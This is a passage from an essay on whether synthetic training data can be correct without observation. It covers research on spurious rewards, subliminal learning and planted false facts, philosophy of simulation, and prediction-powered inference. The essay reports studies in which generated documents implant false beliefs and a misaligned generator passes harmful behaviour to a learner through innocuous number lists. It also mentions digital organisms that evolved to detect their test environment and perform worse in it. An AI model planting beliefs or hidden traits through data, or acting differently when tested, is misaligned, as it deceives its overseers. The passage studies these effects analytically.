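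In this experiment, the intermediate steps were wrong but the final routes were right. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), by Dacheng Li and colleagues, reports the reverse case. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on fully correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more.

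This result doesn't show that errors in general are harmless, because a long solution with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps. The model had also learned a lot of mathematics beforehand. The demonstrations probably taught it to work at length, check its results and go back when something fails, all of which a failed attempt can illustrate.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

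A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have had another source. The researchers traced part of it to the model's existing habit of writing out its reasoning as code. The model was more accurate when it did this, and training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards can have this effect because the training method limits how far one update may change the probability of an answer, and this limit favours behaviour that is already common. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked the useful habit, gained little or nothing.

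*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, suggests that random rewards may have helped Qwen recall memorized answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the same Qwen model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen had evidently seen many of the questions during its earlier training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

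Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one the model learned nothing new about mathematics from the random rewards. The rewards brought out something the model had already acquired in earlier training, which is all the data processing inequality allows. Anyone who tests a new kind of synthetic data on a single family of models could easily mistake this effect for learning.

### False facts and hidden traits

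The errors in the maze records did little harm partly because they followed no pattern that would lead to a wrong route. Consistent errors are more dangerous. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues had a language model write many documents that all treated the same false claim as true, and fine-tuned a learner on them. They tested whether the learner used the claim when reasoning about related questions, kept to it when challenged, and processed it internally in a way that resembled how it processed true statements.

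In these tests, training on the documents often produced what looked like genuine knowledge, while stating the claim in a prompt or editing the model's parameters directly did not. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were easier to dislodge, and the model's internal activity still distinguished them from facts it had learned in the ordinary way. This would be expected if the effect of new text depends on how well it fits everything else the model has learned. A few hundred consistent documents may be enough to establish a wrong opening date for a bridge, which conflicts with hardly anything else the model has read, whereas a false law of physics conflicts with a large part of it.

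Someone who knows the subject can find false claims by reading the documents, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an effect that no reader could detect. The researchers instructed a generator to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a learner on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the learner named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another version, the researchers used a generator that had been fine-tuned to behave badly, and they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The learner still began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions.

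The effect depended on the generator and the learner having the same base model, and it generally disappeared when they had different ones. A short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose that both start with the same parameters and that the generator's have since changed by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the table of numbers that says how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The generator's outputs then differ from the learner's by approximately *J*Δ. If the learner trains to reduce the squared difference, its first small step goes in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the generator's own change is

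Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The learner therefore never moves against the generator's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever the two models' outputs differ. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers that have nothing to do with owls. If the two models had started from different parameters, the same change Δ would have a different effect in each, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind only for a single small step, so they needed experiments to show how strong the effect becomes over a full training run.

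Checking each record for truth doesn't protect against this risk, because a list of numbers contains nothing false. Developers also need to know which model produced the data and how that model behaves. The risk is greatest when they fine-tune one copy of a model to generate training data for another copy.

### Form and fact

A model can learn a form or a skill from false data, but it also learns the data's false claims as facts. The form still has to be right. Random colours left the geometry of the table intact, and worked solutions with wrong answers still had their steps in a sensible order. The benefit disappeared when researchers shuffled the steps or chose an artificial task that didn't exercise the right skill.

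A model trained on records from the braking simulator that omits the 2 from its formula will correctly predict that a car needs four times the distance to stop at twice the speed, and twice the distance at half the friction. But every distance it predicts will be twice as long as it should be. One accurate measurement on a real road would be enough to correct this, because only a constant factor is wrong.

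## Must the correctness of data rest on observation in the end?

One accurate measurement would reveal the error in the braking simulator that doubles every distance. Someone could also find the missing 2 by redoing the derivation, without taking a new measurement. But the derivation starts from the laws of motion, which people accept because of earlier observations, so this second check may still depend on observation. Philosophers of science have argued about such cases for decades, and much of what they say about simulations applies to synthetic training data.

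### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, defends the view that a computer simulation is an argument. The starting values and the rules are its premises, and the output is its conclusion. Beisbart's example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling and swings while someone pushes it, but a braking car works just as well. A simple simulator could proceed in steps of a tenth of a second, from three premises:

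1. The car starts at 20 m/s.
2. In each step, it moves forward by its speed at the beginning of the step times 0.1 seconds.
3. In each step, it loses 0.7 × 9.81 × 0.1, or about 0.69 m/s.

It follows that the car stops after about 30.1 m. A patient person could work this out on paper, and Beisbart thinks the same is true in principle of every simulation. The simulation establishes that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion.

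The exact formula gives 29.1 m. The second premise is slightly false because a real car also slows down within each step, so the simulated car travels a metre too far. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the result is 29.2 m. Computers also round off numbers, so Beisbart weakens the conclusion to a claim about approximate values. Beisbart (2017) later adds that even a good inference isn't enough for knowledge, because people also need reasons to believe that the computer carried out the right one.

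This account explains why a simulation is only as good as its assumptions. It applies less easily to simulations whose assumptions are known to be false. Some simulations of fluids include an artificial viscosity that no real fluid has, and simulations of the early growth of cosmic structure follow particles that don't exist. Beisbart answers that such an argument can be about a model system that resembles the real one. Someone then has to show that the resemblance is close enough.

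Beisbart deliberately leaves that task, called validation, out of the account. This is the account's main weakness for anyone who wants to know whether data are correct. Beisbart points out that validation usually consists of arguments too, but those arguments also have premises. For a braking car, at least one premise is a friction coefficient, which somebody had to measure.

The account also fits language models badly. We can list the premises of the braking simulator and test them one by one, but we can't do this for the premises behind a language model's statement that a bridge opened in 1932. Beisbart doubts that such a black box would count as a simulation. Bouten likewise separates "simulated" data, which come from a theory, from "generated" data, which come from a trained model, and argues that they need different checks. With generated data, people mostly have to check the output,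 because they can't inspect the assumptions.

### Whose observations?

Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, argues that a simulation can provide evidence about the world even if it only draws out what its premises imply. Parker compares the simulation to a pathologist who tells a patient that a tumour is benign. The patient hasn't seen the medical evidence and couldn't interpret it. But if the pathologist is reliable, the diagnosis is evidence that there is medical evidence of a benign tumour, and therefore also evidence that the tumour is benign. Parker calls this higher-order evidence.

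In one of Parker's examples, a meteorologist, Sam, reads a computer forecast of 41 °C for the day after tomorrow. He may not know the recent measurements that went into the forecast, and he lacks some of the specialist knowledge behind the program, so he learns something his own knowledge didn't imply. In another, an astrophysicist, Sarah, simulates how an undiscovered planet would affect icy bodies beyond Neptune. She already accepts the physics in her simulation, so she only learns what her existing knowledge implied, which can still be valuable.

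A model trained on simulated braking records is in much the same position as Sam. It has no access to the friction tests behind the records, but their results reach it through the simulator. If Parker is right, synthetic data can be evidence about the world, and they depend on observations that somebody has already made.

This works only if the simulation is reliable for the question at hand. Sam has good reason to trust the forecasts because he has consulted data on how well earlier ones did. Parker concedes that scientists often have little to compare their results with, for example when they simulate distant places or future conditions.

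### What an experiment can reveal

In *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, Roush (2017) defends the traditional view that experiments are better than simulations, but only when the experimenter and the simulator ask the same question about the actual world and have the same knowledge and skill. In the main example, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden shot alpha particles (helium atoms without their electrons) at very thin gold foil, and a few of the particles bounced almost straight back. Physicists at the time knew that atoms contain positive charge, but not how it is distributed. The leading theory was that it is spread evenly through the atom. In 1911, Ernest Rutherford explained the results by proposing that it is concentrated in a tiny nucleus.

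The distribution of the charge affected where the particles went, even though nobody knew what that distribution was. Someone simulating the experiment in 1909 would have had to choose one, and the output would only have shown the consequences of that choice. Roush concludes that simulation is "always one step behind" because, to answer the question, the person building the simulation needs to know something that the experimenter doesn't need to know.

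For an experiment to have this advantage, the sample must also share the unknown property with the target, the things the researchers want to learn about. Roush argues that the two must belong to the same kind in the relevant respect. She rejects other philosophers' suggestion that sharing a material is enough, since a rubber ball and a rubber tyre behave quite differently. The kind can be manufactured as well as natural. Testers can find out how a tyre model grips a dry road without knowing what is in the rubber, because the manufacturer makes every tyre of that model in the same way.

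For training data, this is the best reason to collect records even when a good simulator exists. A measured braking distance reflects everything that acted on the car, including anything the simulator's builders left out or didn't think of. Roush accepts that a simulation can be just as good as an experiment if no unknown factor affects the answer. But people can be wrong about whether they know enough, and an experiment can provide an independent check.

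Critics can reply that researchers seldom face such an equal choice. Nobody can experiment on the whole climate, for example, and Roush agrees that practical and moral limits often determine the choice. Experimenters also have to justify generalizing from their sample to the target. Roush notes that a drug may affect one person's liver differently from another's, so it isn't enough that both are human.

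### Are some simulations as good as measurements?

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, recommends that people stop judging research by whether it counts as an experiment or a simulation. One of Parke's cases is an experiment in Richard Lenski's laboratory that began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli* bacteria. The populations had passed 50,000 generations by 2010.

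Biologists drew two very different conclusions from these bacteria. Three of the populations developed much higher mutation rates, which suggested that disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* could do the same. In one population, the average cell size grew in sudden steps, which suggested an explanation for sudden changes in the fossil record. The first inference relies on close biological kinship. The second relies on a similar process under similar conditions, such as a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations, regardless of the organism. Although the bacteria are real, this second inference is justified in the way people usually justify conclusions from a model.

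Parke also rejects the idea that only experiments can produce real surprises. In a program called Avida, "digital organisms" copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted to stop them from adapting, so they ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed those that did better. The population kept adapting anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and perform worse in it. The programmers had not intended this. It was a discovery about what selection can produce in a program, but it would take further evidence to establish whether anything similar happens in bacteria.

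Roush and Parke disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Parke accepts that science as a whole depends on empirical data, and Roush doesn't claim that every experiment is better than every simulation. Roush asks which method would be better if both were equally available, while Parke asks which is better in a particular case. Developers choosing between a well-tested simulator and a thousand hasty recordings face Parke's question.

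The philosopher Margaret Morrison went further. According to Giere's *Is computer simulation changing the face of experimentation?* (2009), she considered running a simulation to be on a par with a traditional experiment, so that its output counts as a measurement. The argument is that measurements depend on models too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a later version of it. In particle physics, much of the work called experimental takes place after the detector has recorded its data, when physicists vary parameters and compare the results. Anyone who dismisses simulations because they only manipulate values would have to dismiss much of this physics as well.

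Giere accepts the similarities but rejects the conclusion. In a traditional experiment, researchers interact causally with the system they want to know about, and the result can make them more or less confident that their model fits it. A computer experiment stays within the simulation, so it can't change that confidence. This objection seems right, at least in that rerunning a simulator can't show that one of its equations is false.

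Simulated values can still be more accurate than measured ones. Parker (2009) argues in *Does matter really matter?* that simulation studies are themselves material experiments in a straightforward sense, and questions how much it matters that an experiment uses the same material as its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the solar system, where a simulation based on the best models represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. Astronomers trust those models because they have compared them with observations for centuries, so the simulation's credibility still depends on earlier measurements.

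### How simulations earn trust

Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of simulation, has tried to explain where this trust comes from when there is little to compare the results with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view of knowledge from simulations as "downward", "motley" and "autonomous". It is downward because it usually starts from an accepted theory, and motley because it also depends on approximations, programming tricks and hardware. It is autonomous because people can't fully check it against observations, which are often scarce in the areas where simulations are most useful. Winsberg argues that simulation techniques, like laboratory instruments, gain trust by working well on many problems over many years.

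In practice, people check a simulation piece by piece. For the braking simulator, they could shorten the time step and see whether the distance settles towards one value, as it does when it goes from 30.1 to 29.2 and then towards 29.1 m. This is part of what engineers call verification, which means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly. They could also compare the friction coefficient with laboratory tests of tyres, and a few complete simulated stops with real ones. These comparisons are part of validation, which means checking whether the equations describe the world well enough.

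Winsberg warns that the two can't always be separated, since modellers sometimes choose equations that cancel out errors in the calculation. Suppose a programmer notices that the simulator with steps of a tenth of a second gives a stopping distance of 30.1 m, while real cars stop after 29.1 m. Raising the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.725 corrects the result. But if the programmer raises the coefficient for ice in the same proportion, the simulator gives about 198 m instead of the correct 204 m. The two errors cancel on dry roads but not on ice, so a comparison on dry roads alone would miss them.

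A good track record can also mislead people about new uses. The encyclopedia reports objections from the philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado, who point out that complex simulations often combine components in ways that nobody has tested. Trust in the experts who built each component doesn't automatically carry over to the finished program. The track record consists largely of earlier comparisons with the world, so Winsberg's account still seems to rely on observation, made over many years and projects.

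Those comparisons are weaker evidence if they are circular. Bouten describes the danger of evaluating a simulation against a dataset that its own output helped to shape. If someone filled the gaps in a set of measured stops with simulated ones, the simulator would agree with those simulated stops even if it was wrong.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

Agreement between records is one possible alternative to observation. Coherentists in the theory of knowledge hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and a large set of generated records can fit together very well. But in *Philosophical Investigations* (§265), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that a justification has to appeal to something independent. He imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The extra copies don't help, since they would match the first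 one even if the story were false.

Suppose a source reports a claim with probability *p* if the claim is true and *q* if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *p*/*q*. If the odds of ice on a road are 1 to 9, and a program reports ice on 60% of icy roads and 30% of other roads, one report raises the odds to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. Independent reports from three such programs raise the odds to 8 to 9, or 47%. If the second and third programs only repeat the first, the probability stays at 18%. If *p* equals *q*, the reports are unrelated to the facts, and even a thousand independent sources leave the odds unchanged.

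Agreement is most convincing when there are many ways to be wrong, as the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued about unreliable witnesses who tell the same story. Suppose two websites each name the day a bridge opened, out of 1,000 possible days. Each has a 10% chance of knowing the date and otherwise picks a day at random. One site's answer alone has about a 10% chance of being right. If both independently name the same day, the probability rises to 93%, because two guessers would rarely pick the same day.

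This is a good argument for taking agreement seriously, and it is why developers can sometimes use a model's most common answer as a label. But the argument depends on the 10% chance that a site knows the date. If that chance is zero, the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 after both reports. If one site copied the other, the probability stays at 10%.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent story is more probable, even when everything else is equal and the sources are independent and somewhat reliable. An example with invented numbers shows how such a guarantee can fail. Two stories contain three claims each, and every claim comes from a different source. Before any source reports, each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. Story A also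 has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 70% chance of containing three, while story B has a 90% chance of containing exactly two.

Let *x* stand for *q*/*p*, which is small for reliable sources. Every false claim makes the full set of reports less probable by a factor of *x*, so after all three reports the probability that the whole story is true is

- 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2*x* + 0.7*x*³) for story A;
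- 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*x*²) for story B.

Story A is more probable than story B when the sources are fairly unreliable (*x* = 0.5), at 35% against 31%, but less probable when they are reliable (*x* = 0.1), at 83% against 92%. The stories themselves don't change, so no score for how well their claims fit together could rank them correctly in both cases.

A coherentist can answer that people also use coherence to judge observations, as when they decide that a thermometer is faulty because its reading differs from those of five others. This shows that a single observation can be doubted. But the agreement among the other five is informative only because each of them responds to the temperature.

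Language models trained on much the same web pages are only partly independent sources. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors of statistics journals discussed a related problem in August 2026. One editor asked whether an AI system that checks a proof might repeat the error of the system that wrote it, and the panel agreed that confirmation by a second automated system is not proof of correctness. This caution is sensible for a second language model, but it seems too strict for a proof checker such as Lean, which applies fixed rules and doesn't share a language model's tendencies.

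### Should learners check their own knowledge?

In *Verification, the Key to AI* (2001), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. The chess computer Deep Blue could check whether a move was good by searching ahead. By contrast, when people type facts into a database, they also have to find and correct its errors, which becomes unmanageable as the database grows.

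Verification in Sutton's sense doesn't always require observation, since a chess program can check a move by following the rules. But a system that predicts how far cars travel on ice has to compare its predictions with how far they actually travel. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, argue that AI systems should increasingly learn from the consequences of their own actions. They want rewards to come from measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and not only from people's judgments of a plan before anyone has tried it.

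Their most persuasive argument is historical. A system that had learned only from human thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics to explain physical problems. More text of the same kind wouldn't have led it to quantum mechanics, because physicists needed new experiments to find where the old theory failed.

People who consider human and generated data sufficient for most purposes can reasonably reply that books and web pages already contain the results of far more observations than one system could make, and that a learner usually hasn't absorbed all of them. Models have learned a great deal from rewritten web pages, and sometimes from labels they produced themselves, without making any new observations. Similarly, most people know their own date of birth, though hardly anyone has verified it.

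Philosophers have developed this last point into a theory of trust. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to rely on testimony unless they have reason to doubt it. Some philosophers, including Beisbart, have drawn on this view to argue that scientists may trust simulations in a similar way. Symons and Alvarado object that such trust has to be earned. They argue that people trust a mathematician's calculations because that mathematician has been right before, not merely because mathematics is reliable.

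The reply shows that learners can rely on other people's observations, so Sutton's principle seems too strict as a condition for knowledge. It is more convincing as advice about correcting errors, because a system that can compare its predictions with results doesn't have to wait for someone else to notice a mistake. But a learner's own experience is limited, and sometimes dangerous to collect. It would be irresponsible to let a braking system learn about ice by sliding into other cars, and a cautious system that never drives on ice will learn nothing about it.

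### How many observations are enough?

Even when observation is necessary, a small amount of it may be enough to correct a large amount of generated data. In *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues developed a method that combines many labels from a model with a few observed ones, for example to estimate from satellite images how much of the Amazon rainforest people have cleared.

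Suppose a road agency wants to know what share of the road sections in Lapland is icy on a winter morning. It picks 10,000 sections at random, and a model labels 62% of them "yes" on the basis of weather data. Inspectors then visit 200 other sections, also picked at random, and compare what they find with the model's labels. The model wrongly says "yes" 14 times and wrongly says "no" 4 times. It therefore overstates the share of icy sections by (14 − 4)/200, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

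62% − 5% = 57%.

The agency doesn't need to know why the model makes mistakes. Suppose *f* is the model's label and *Y* is the true one, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The method takes the average of *f* in the large sample and subtracts the average of *f* − *Y* in the small one. Apart from chance differences, the average of *f* is the same in both samples, so it cancels and leaves the average of *Y*.

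The uncertainty has two sources. The choice of the 10,000 sections contributes a variance of 0.62 × 0.38/10,000, or about 0.00002. The difference *f* − *Y* is 1 in 14 cases, −1 in 4 and 0 in the other 182, so its variance is 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875. Dividing this by 200 gives the variance from estimating the model's error, about 0.00044. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these two contributions, about 0.0215.

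| Data used | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 generated labels, uncorrected | 62% | 0.005, ignoring the model's errors |
| 200 inspections alone | About 57% | 0.035 |
| Both, combined by the method | 57% | 0.0215 |

(The second row assumes that the inspectors find about 57% of their sections icy.) The agency would have to visit about 530 sections to reach a standard error of 0.0215 by inspection alone, so the generated labels save about 330 visits. Without the correction, the labels would have made the agency very confident in a wrong figure.

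More generated labels would hardly improve the result. Even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of about 0.021, because only more inspections can reduce the uncertainty about the model's mistakes. The model also has to be reasonably good. If it labelled sections by tossing a coin, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 0.05, larger than that of the inspections alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving less weight to a poor model's labels.

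The most important assumption is that the 200 inspected sections are a random sample of the roads the agency wants to know about. Suppose the inspectors visit only main roads, where the model makes no mistakes. The correction is then zero, and the agency reports 62% with a small standard error. A random sample from January can't correct the labels for March either, if the model makes different mistakes when the snow begins to melt. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of road the inspectors never visited.

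The standard formulas also assume that the model didn't train on the 200 inspected sections, since it would probably make fewer mistakes on those than elsewhere. And the inspectors have to be right. If they mistake wet roads for icy ones, their error will carry over into the final estimate.

The same idea can help with training. Developers can calculate a learner's average loss on the generated labels, then correct it by the difference between its average losses on the observed and generated labels in the small sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover simple cases, such as fitting a straight line. With enough data, training then moves the learner toward the relation that holds on real roads, even though most of its labels came from a model.

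Rare cases remain difficult to assess. If 1% of the sections are bridges, which freeze sooner than other roads, the inspectors will visit only about two bridges, far too few to show how often the model is wrong about them. The method also can't correct individual records, because it doesn't show which labels are wrong. The model was wrong about 18 of the 200 inspected sections, so about 900 of the 10,000 generated labels are probably wrong.
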